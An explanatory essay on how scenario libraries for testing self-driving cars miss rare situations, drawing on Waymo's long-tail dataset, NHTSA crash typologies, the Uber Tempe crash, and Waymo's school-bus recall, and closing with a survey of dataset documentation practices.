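Waymo's logs cover millions of miles, some driven by its software and some by people. Xu and colleagues divided them into eleven clusters: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, "spotlight" and others. They then wrote rules for finding scenarios. The construction rules cover road closures that change the route and uniformed people directing traffic. The cyclist rules cover groups of cyclists and anyone losing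 control of a bicycle nearby. Software applied the rules to labels Waymo's systems had already attached to the logs, such as which objects were present and how they moved. Human reviewers then removed whatever they did not consider long-tail.

For one recent batch of logs, the search went as follows.

| Stage | Miles left | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic rules | 6,888 | about 0.1% |
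| After human reviewers kept 30% | about 2,070 | about 0.03% |

The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Clips of that length would total about 22 hours, but Xu and colleagues report roughly 12. The batch in the table was a case study, so some of the clips may come from elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues say the situations in their dataset occur with a frequency below 0.03%. This is a share of miles for all the clusters combined, or about one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on similar roads would encounter these situations in about three of those miles. The figure also depends on how strict the rules and the reviewers were. If the reviewers had kept 60% of the clips, these situations would have looked twice as common.

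One rule in the intersection cluster flags interactions with rails and cable cars. Cable cars in the street are a San Francisco speciality, and Waymo's robotaxis there need to handle them, so the rule makes sense for Waymo. An engineer in Zurich would not have thought of cable cars and would hardly have counted trams as rare. The rule is misleading only if a developer elsewhere treats the eleven clusters as a general list of what is rare in traffic.

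The labels limit the search as well. If Waymo's software had labeled a woman pushing a handcart as a parked vehicle, a rule about pedestrians would miss her, and a library of rare scenarios most needs cases like hers. The spotlight cluster may help. Xu and colleagues describe it in one place as manually selected and in another as found by searching the database with Gemini, Google's AI model, for certain long-tail objects. Such a search may find objects that the labels missed, but someone first has to think of searching for them.

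The debris cluster includes animals along with furniture, large boxes, broken glass and flooded roads. It is one of the three largest clusters, and its total doesn't show how many of the clips contain animals. A team that tracked its progress by cluster could fail to notice its cars getting worse at avoiding dogs if they were also getting better at avoiding cardboard. The grouping doesn't show that Waymo's cars treat a dog like a box, however.

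To show that their clips are rarer than those in other datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score scenes from each dataset between 0 and 100. The model received front-camera images and a prompt describing four tiers of rarity, based on complexity, risk and long-tail factors. The top tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and its dataset scored higher than the others throughout. The assessment is less impartial than Xu and colleagues claim. A chaotic junction can score highly for risk and complexity even if thousands of people drive through it every day. The scores also depend on what was common in Gemini's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. And since Gemini had helped find some of the clips, its scores may be biased towards scenes it had already selected.

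The cities appear only as letters, for confidentiality. Most clips come from cities L, K and J, and the remaining cities appear only in the test data. Holding some cities back is good practice because it tests whether a model can cope with streets it hasn't seen. But without the names, an outside researcher who finds few clips of a situation can't tell whether it is uncommon in those cities or the rules missed it.

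Waymo's raters also decided what counts as good driving. For each clip, they chose three possible paths for the car and scored each one, starting from 10. They took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if several faults occurred together. A path with a single safety fault therefore scores 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. In one internal test, training on the new dataset raised a model's average score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22, so a library of rare clips may be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for fixing them.

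### From police reports to a simulator

Crash records are an older source of scenarios. In the 1990s General Motors made a list from a national crash database and samples of police reports in Michigan and North Carolina. The company started with 100 scenarios, each making up about 1% of the crash problem, and merged similar ones until 44 were left. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, combined this list with one from the US Department of Transportation. The combined list has 37 scenarios. Each describes what the vehicles were doing just before a crash, except for one labeled "other".

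The typology represents about 5.9 million crashes in 2004 that involved at least one car, van, sports utility vehicle or light pickup. Its 36 scenarios other than "other" account for 99.4% of these crashes, but the categories are broad. "Pedestrian crash without prior vehicle maneuver" covers a jogger, a child chasing a ball and the woman with the handcart. The crash count also excludes crashes that nobody reported to the police.

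Najm and colleagues ranked the scenarios by several measures, including number of crashes and "functional years" lost, a measure of the harm done by death and injury. Running into a stopped vehicle ahead was the most frequent, with 975,000 crashes and 240,000 years lost. Losing control without having begun a manoeuvre caused 529,000 crashes but 478,000 lost years, nearly four times as many per crash. Collisions between vehicles travelling in opposite directions, with neither making a manoeuvre, ranked fourth by years lost but outside the top five by frequency. An engineer choosing five scenarios from the same records would therefore get a different list depending on the measure.

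Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019) updated the typology in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, arranging 36 scenarios into nine groups that cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones. Animals have their own group, as they had two categories of their own in 2007. The typology counts collisions, and American drivers hit many animals, so animals were unlikely to be grouped with debris.

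CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard for driving software, later also used the typology. It is unclear exactly how many scenarios it took over. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* page refers to "10 traffic scenarios selected from the NHTSA pre-crash typology" but lists 21, or 24 with variants. Zimmerlin (2024), in a master's thesis on version 2.0 of the leaderboard, counts 38. The figure of 10 may date from an earlier version, and the other totals probably differ because people divide the scenarios more or less finely. Version 2.1, which CARLA introduced in March 2025, changed the scoring but kept the scenarios.

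Some details in the police reports are missing from the simulator's 24 scenarios. None of the scenarios mentions a tram or names an animal, although one involves an "unexpected entity" that could be a deer. CARLA has also added situations that the 37 official categories don't name, such as an opening car door and an emergency vehicle coming up from behind.

American traffic law is built into the scenarios too. At a junction without signals, CARLA gives priority to whoever enters first. In much of continental Europe, drivers at an unmarked junction give way to traffic from the right, so a car trained to pass this test might fail to give way in Lyon. Both the typology and CARLA also include a left turn across oncoming traffic, which is dangerous only where people drive on the right.

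*Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) uses Singapore's traffic to illustrate a system of labels for scenarios. People in Singapore drive on the left, so the dangerous turn is the right turn, which crosses oncoming traffic. In one of the paper's examples, an oncoming vehicle turns right across the car's path. De Gelder and Op den Camp write that this example assumes "right-hand traffic", which must be a slip, because the two paths would not cross if people drove on the right.

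A bigger problem is that crash records show where human drivers fail. People rarely have trouble understanding a row of traffic cones, so misreading them is not a crash category, yet in 2021 a Waymo car misread cones closing a lane and ended up blocking traffic. The international standards body ISO separates crash types from test scenarios. Its technical report on pre-crash classification, *Road vehicles*, excludes test scenarios describing the domain in which an automated vehicle operates.

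### National libraries and international standards

Several countries have built scenario libraries for their own roads, an idea made popular by the German project PEGASUS. According to the survey *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), the PEGASUS database could combine road recordings with data from traffic simulations and driving simulators. The system estimated how likely each situation was, sorted the recordings into predefined scenarios and turned their details into frequency distributions. An engineer could then see, for instance, how often drivers cut in at a given distance. But this sorting leaves out recordings that fit none of the predefined scenarios, which are likely to include the strangest cases.

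PEGASUS covers only motorways. So does SAKURA, a Japanese database that also draws its distributions from recorded data and converts them into a test plan for simulation. *scenario.center* (2024), which presents a newer database, states that existing ones either lack urban scenarios or can't put scenarios of the same type on a common scale. Motorways are a reasonable place to start because they have fewer kinds of road user, but the resulting libraries therefore contain little about pedestrians, cyclists or trams.

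Safety Pool, based at the University of Warwick, stores scenarios written in a language designed for describing them. The contents of such a library depend on who contributes to it. A common language makes scenarios easier to share, but it doesn't help developers find situations that nobody has written down.

Singapore set up its own test centre, CETRAN, at Nanyang Technological University. In MDDI's *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park*, the government said that vehicles would have to cope with local traffic rules, driving behaviour, road design and the tropical climate. The climate alone justifies local tests, because rain can fall at any time of day and makes objects harder to detect. *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios* (Garcia Guerra and Teng, 2023) notes that cameras and laser sensors normally detect objects at 200 to 250 metres, and that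 rain greatly shortens this range. A developer who built a scenario library from drives in Arizona would treat rain as rare, though it is common in Singapore.

Garcia Guerra and Teng, who work at CETRAN, acknowledge that most of its test scenarios involve one other road user or none. CETRAN creates edge cases in the classical sense, by setting values in these simple scenarios to extremes. But the two point out that many serious accidents and near misses come from several road users and a sequence of events. They therefore wrote a catalogue of things that make a scene difficult for a self-driving car and tried it on incidents from a Singapore database, including one with a jaywalking pedestrian pushing a stroller.

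The catalogue draws on an ISO standard, a Waymo white paper and a French guide to safety demonstrations. Borrowing saves work and adds hazards that a small country might not have recorded. But libraries can agree because they copied the same lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks.

The international standards mostly regulate how developers use scenarios and leave the choice of scenarios open, so two developers can follow the same standards and test quite different ones. ISO 34502 gives guidance on a scenario-based process for evaluating safety on limited-access highways. ISO 34504 covers how to categorise scenarios. Its supporters say in TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that shared definitions remove ambiguity for regulators and help teams within a company work together.

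ISO 21448 addresses the problem of missing cases more directly. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera feeds a working program that fails to recognise a person in an unusual coat. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones. As Rahmani and colleagues explain, it aims to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by having developers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that can set off dangerous behaviour. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. Residents may have known about a scenario for years, and asking them could be the cheapest way for the developer to learn about it.

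### The defence that a library need only fit the road

No library can contain every scenario, and developers can leave out those beyond the operational design domain, the limits they declare for their own system. De Gelder and Op den Camp conclude that tests outside this domain are unnecessary because nobody expects the system to work there.

On this account, developers draw their tests from the library situations that fall within the car's operational design domain. Snow is outside that domain for a car that drives only in Singapore, so testing it in snow would take time without making anyone there safer. This is also a partial answer to the complaint about vantage points. If a car will only drive in one city, recordings from that city are a better guide than a sample of the whole world, and the car may need a rule about cable cars.

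The defence leaves out situations that are in O but missing from S. De Gelder and Op den Camp show this gap in their diagram and accept that their scenarios won't cover all of reality. A developer can exclude heavy rain or unlit roads from its domain, but not the people who use the streets it has chosen. A car approved for dry city streets at up to 30 miles an hour will meet everyone who crosses those streets, including people on crutches. The weather can also change during a journey, so the car at least needs to notice that it is leaving its domain and stop safely.

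A written description of the domain won't necessarily reveal which scenarios a library is missing. These descriptions often list features, such as road type, speed and weather, and the values each can take. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that many corner cases would by definition be missing from such a list. Combining the listed values can produce odd scenarios, such as fog on a roundabout, but not a sequence of events that becomes dangerous only as it unfolds.

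De Gelder and Op den Camp knew of no unambiguous method for defining a domain, and they suggested describing it with the same scenario categories that organise the library. This would make the two easy to compare, but it would hide anything missing from both. If the library has no category for handcarts, the description of the domain will have none either, and the library will appear to cover the domain completely. An independent check would need another source, such as a survey of who uses the streets.

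Gaps in the library also affect estimates of risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a calculation that adds up, over the scenarios in the domain,

exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the crash.

Exposure is how often a scenario occurs, which engineers can estimate from continuous recordings of traffic. The calculation improves on counting miles because it includes severity. But a scenario missing from the library adds nothing to the sum, so leaving it out can only make the car look safer, as when engineers reweight a log that lacks a whole city.

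Exposure can even affect which collisions a developer is responsible for preventing. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite a method that uses statistics to decide which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable in a given domain. If the statistics come from a place where a situation is uncommon, a developer could treat it as unforeseeable in a place where residents see it every week.

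Their main remedy is to connect the libraries. Organisations usually collect scenarios from one country or region and store them in their own format, so the European project SUNRISE developed a way to search several databases from one access point. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the results cover a given domain and how representative they are. A developer whose cars have never encountered a tram could then use scenarios recorded in a city with many trams. But the search will find those scenarios only if a contributor labelled trams as a separate category, and de Gelder and Op den Camp say that their own labels for road users cover only the most common types.

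## What happened when cars met people and roads that the tests had left out?

Cars have failed for quite different reasons when they met situations missing from a scenario library, though people tend to blame the gap. Recording more data helps a developer that has never met the situation, but it does little if the developer's cars have passed the same spot thousands of times with software designed to ignore the problem, or if the software contains an ordinary mistake.

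### Moose, kangaroos and autorickshaws

In 2017 Volvo's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the national broadcaster that kangaroos were confusing the company's system for detecting large animals. Volvo is Swedish and had built the system largely because of moose, which Swedish drivers hit about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Pickett explained in Auto Connected Car's *Self-driving Volvos Out-Smarted by Kangaroos* (2017) that a kangaroo in mid-leap looked further away than it was, and then closer again when it landed. Presumably the software judged distance partly by where an animal's feet appeared in the picture. Moose keep their feet on the ground, so more moose footage would not have exposed the mistake.

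Kangaroos are involved in about 20,000 car accidents a year in Australia, and moose in about 7,300 a year in Sweden. Per person, the rates are similar, so neither animal is an edge case in its own country.

The Drive called the problem a critical flaw. That seems harsh, because Volvo found it by testing in a new country, and finding such problems is the purpose of those tests. Volvo had been testing in Australia since October 2015 and had sent safety experts to film kangaroos by the roadside.

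Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) built the Indian Driving Dataset because the standard datasets showed mostly orderly traffic in Europe and North America. It has about 10,000 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore. Models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mainly German street images, did worse on the Indian images than models trained on Indian ones. The Indian dataset's categories include autorickshaws, animals, and the unpaved ground beside the road that people drive on. A model without a category for autorickshaws will label them as something else, perhaps cars or motorcycles, and any software that predicts their movements from that label will start from the wrong assumptions.

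### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

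| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
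| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. Even if it had begun braking gently, as Uber's design required, it could have stopped in less than half that distance.

Herzberg walked across the road for more than five seconds, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it generally treated her as standing still. If it then kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it expected her to travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

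The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Elsewhere, though, the NTSB says the software might have predicted from a person's speed that they would cross in the middle of a block, if it had steadily classified them as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the design permitted hard braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then, hard braking could not prevent it. The car instead sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, and it hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

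Uber knew the road well, as its cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. At the NTSB's request, the city counted pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet with no pavements and found 66 in one day, although a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross, which suggest that some people were tempted to. Yet no pedestrian had been recorded killed or injured there in ten years, so a scenario library drawn from crash records would have had no pedestrian case from this road.

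Uber had also said that its tests in Tempe would avoid highways, heavy rain or snow, and speeds above 45 miles an hour. These limits didn't affect who would be crossing the road. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thought that drugs might have affected her judgment, but it is not unusual for people to cross in the wrong place.

The crash had causes besides the omission of jaywalkers. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car less than five months before the crash.

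The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which is related to the systems that kangaroos confused. It was set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. City Safety avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but the simulations suggest that equipment already on sale could handle a person walking across a road.

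Uber's fixes support the same reading. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That estimate was made with hindsight, but the changes the NTSB describes are to the software's design and didn't depend on collecting more footage of people pushing bicycles.

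### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether pedestrian detectors work equally well for people with lighter and darker skin. They had people label pedestrians in a large American driving dataset by skin tone. Standard detectors were, on average, about five percentage points less accurate for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap.

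Age seems to make a bigger difference. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled pedestrians by age, gender and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version of the paper, from 2023, also reported a gap of about 7.5 points by skin tone, but the later version emphasises age.

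These results are some years old and come from research models that use only camera images, so they don't show that any robotaxi misses children at these rates. Robotaxis such as Waymo's also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light and doesn't depend on a camera's view of someone's skin. Missing data may not fully explain the gap for children. Children are smaller and take up fewer pixels, so a detector could do worse on them even if it had trained on as many children as adults.

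Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, recounts testing several models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She showed them a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and all the models would have driven on and hit her. The developers told Treviranus that the models were immature and had not yet seen enough people in wheelchairs. When she tested the models again after they had been trained on more data, they would still have hit her friend, and with greater confidence.

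Treviranus guessed that the models had learned how wheelchairs move on average and so predicted that this one would go the other way. Nobody can check the anecdote, because the systems are unnamed and no measurements were published. But the mechanism is plausible, and it resembles what happened in Tempe, where the label "bicycle" led the system to predict a direction of travel. A developer that counted the wheelchairs in its training data would have recorded an improvement, and would have noticed the problem only if it had counted them by how they move.

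### Why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses

In the United States, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop and wait. The industry already knew about this situation in 2018, when Uber's test cars carried a tablet on which operators could flag events of interest. The NTSB's example of such an event is a stopped school bus.

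NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation in October 2025. By then Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo's explanation, filed with NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows why that mileage was a poor guide. Its cars have a feature that stops them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The feature had not caused this before. Most of the 100 million miles were therefore driven on software without the fault, so a clean record over them would have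 been no evidence about the new version.

Waymo noticed the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and in December it declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin Independent School District in Texas could see the problem from its buses, because in 2024 it had put cameras on all 519 of them to catch drivers who pass illegally. In a letter to Waymo, the district complained that the company's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week, and that five violations had come after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the correction, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

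That excuse no longer held by December, when the district tried to help. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January the total had reached 24.

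One later case suggests why more pictures of buses might not have helped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane street. Three human drivers passed the bus on the other side. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth driver passed, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out, followed by a fifth driver.

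The software had apparently recognised enough to stop the car and send the right question to a human remote assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. A scenario library with many school buses could still lack this case, because the case also depends on the assistant. A parking lot test might easily miss it too, if the assistants behave differently there or nothing prompts the cars to request help.

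Koopman's working definition, under which a mistake points to something missing from the training data, fits these events poorly. According to the recall, two parts of the software worked against each other, and the January case involved a human error. The developer's vantage point mainly affected how soon the company learned of the problem and how seriously it responded, while the district saw the incidents from the bus, where the children were in view.

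A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had come after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) that Waymo replied it had made major improvements and had received no school-bus citation since March.

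Waymo's reply deserves some weight. There are roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks means a rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what the Austin district had been recording. If the district still watches as closely and issues citations as readily as before, Waymo has probably fixed most of the problem, though months after it first said it had.

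### Safer overall, and worse at one thing

Waymo published very good crash figures over the same period. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said when it announced the recall that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did, which works out to about 92% fewer.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, report the same percentage and explain how they calculated it. They counted Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, using the reports that the company must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives and for injuries not reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes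 that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries.

A company's study of its own product calls for some caution, and adjusting for unreported crashes involves judgment. But the differences are so large that no reasonable adjustment seems likely to remove them. Little can be concluded about deaths from the comparison, because even average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over this distance.

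These figures don't contradict the school district. Crash comparisons leave out illegal passes that don't cause a crash, and none of the passes in Waymo's filing caused one. A car could repeatedly pass stopped school buses without crashing, as long as no child was in the way. In one of the Austin incidents, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road.

A comparison of total injuries could hide the problem even if it counted every injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus. Over the same distance, robotaxis injure three pedestrians beside stopped school buses and about five elsewhere. Total injuries fall by about 92%, but injuries beside stopped school buses triple.

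This combination is quite likely with automated cars. Much of their advantage comes from never being drunk, tired or busy with a phone, which helps on nearly every mile. Their faults are more concentrated, because cars that share software also share its mistakes. Human drivers make many different mistakes, and some learn from a fine. Hafezizadeh said that illegal passes in Austin had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the cameras arrived, and he credited a drop in repeat offenders. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars in effect behaved like one driver who kept reoffending.

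Those 7,000 passes also show how badly people drive around school buses. Waymo's 24 violations, in about half a school year, were roughly 0.7% of the total. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.7% of the encounters with stopped buses. Waymo said in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but confirming that would require a count of encounters as well as violations.

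The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. There was a reasonable argument against stopping the whole service, since many passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who injure more pedestrians and also pass school buses. But Waymo could instead have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during those hours, which would have given up much less of the safety benefit. The district could have told it where the stops were.

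## Does dataset documentation show who and what is missing?

The Austin school district could count Waymo's illegal passes because it had cameras on its own buses. People outside a company rarely have an independent way to check a dataset. Even if they can download it, they can't tell from the photographs or tweets alone who collected them, where, or whom the collectors missed. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording this information, and a developer that filled one in honestly would be describing its own vantage point.

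### What the forms cover

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan.

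In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a form for documenting collections of speech and writing. It has more questions about people, because age, region and class affect how people write, and a labeller's background affects how they read. Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of conference papers in which between 33% and 81% of the papers didn't name the language they studied. In those papers the language always appeared to be English, and the researchers presumably thought this too obvious to mention.

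| | Datasheet | Data statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data | Who created it, for which organisation, and who paid | Why the collectors chose these texts; details about the collectors are optional |
| Where | Only as an example, in a question about whether the sample is representative | Time and place of the speech or writing |
| From whom | Subgroups and their shares, if the dataset identifies any | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, class and any speech disorder |
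| Who labelled it | No separate question; there is one about who took part in collection and their pay | The same personal details, plus relevant training |
| For what use | Original purpose, other possible uses and unsuitable ones | Indirectly, through the reasons for choosing the texts |

A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model instead of a dataset. It covers the model's intended uses, training data and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people.

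Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Here is a shortened version.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for choosing these texts | To study hate speech detection; the researchers searched for contentious terms, some of them suggested by feminist Facebook groups |
| Language | English, including Australian and American; other varieties unknown |
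| Writers | More than 1,500 accounts; probably mostly white and mostly native speakers; gender and class unknown |
| Labellers | 1,065 crowdworkers, mainly from Europe and the Americas, and 16 experts in feminism, nearly all native speakers of Danish |
| Time and place | Twitter, April 2013 to December 2015; about 23% of the tweets react to an Australian cooking show |

A developer in Lagos who wanted to filter hate speech could see from this that nobody had checked whether the tweets include Nigerian English. The entries marked "unknown", which Bender and Friedman make a point of including, also help. If they were left blank, a reader might think the information was recorded elsewhere and go looking for it.

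### What people fill in

Most datasets have had no documentation of this kind. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with anything written on it, though those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues used software to check whether each section had any content, so even one vague sentence could count as a completed section. The section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

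In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin read the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. They found that 95% of the pages described tasks people had already used the data for. Only 19% gave the collection period, 8% had information about the people who collected the data, and 2% described uses to avoid. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 18% of 321 dataset cards documented the source of the data.

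The layout of the repository's page greatly affected what dataset creators documented. Links to papers or systems that used the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of those at the University of California, Irvine, but for none on the other two repositories, Kaggle and OpenML. Rondina and colleagues explain that creators mostly supplied information when the repository had a field for it and almost never when it didn't. This is encouraging because fields are easy to add, but it also means that whoever designs the page largely decides what outsiders will learn.

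Research papers contain more information about a dataset than download pages do. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers describing mostly popular datasets and recorded which of the 30 fields in Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset descriptions, could be filled in from each paper. People checked the answers for 102 papers, and a language model read the other 500 without human review.

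| Field | Papers that people checked | Papers that only a model read |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| Period of collection | 26% | 21% |

Even 43% is an overestimate. For MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions for testing language models, the accepted entry under annotator demographics is "Graduate and undergraduate students". This counts as documented, although it omits the students' country. None of the 30 fields is for the place of collection, though a team could mention it in the free-text description. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant files compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026, but a team could complete every field without naming a country.

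Arda and colleagues want software to draft these descriptions from the papers, which would save authors some tedious work. But Gebru and colleagues specifically didn't want anyone to automate datasheets, because they hoped answering the questions would make creators think about what they were doing. A program that extracts answers from a finished paper can't have that effect, since the data is already collected.

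Model cards have a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards on Hugging Face covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements, while roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Separate results for different groups would better show whom a model fails, but Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, found them rare in 200 conference papers from 2017 to 2021, when model cards were new.

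### Auditing one language at a time

Careful documentation can still mislead if it describes a collection only as a whole. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) give the example of a collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples. Its share for one language might be a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked. They therefore audited each language's part of a collection separately.

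XTREMESPEECH, a hate-speech dataset covering four countries, used local fact-checkers as annotators and has a full data statement. But the annotators of the Kenyan part barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only about 8% of that part is purely in Swahili. A developer who read the data statement and assumed that the Swahili labels were reliable would have been wrong.

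The audit covers 21 resources for testing or training language models on harmful content in three languages. Hausa represents low-resource languages, although it is one of the three African languages with the most speakers. Swahili represents mid-resource languages and French represents high-resource ones. The audit includes 25 single-language slices of these resources: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

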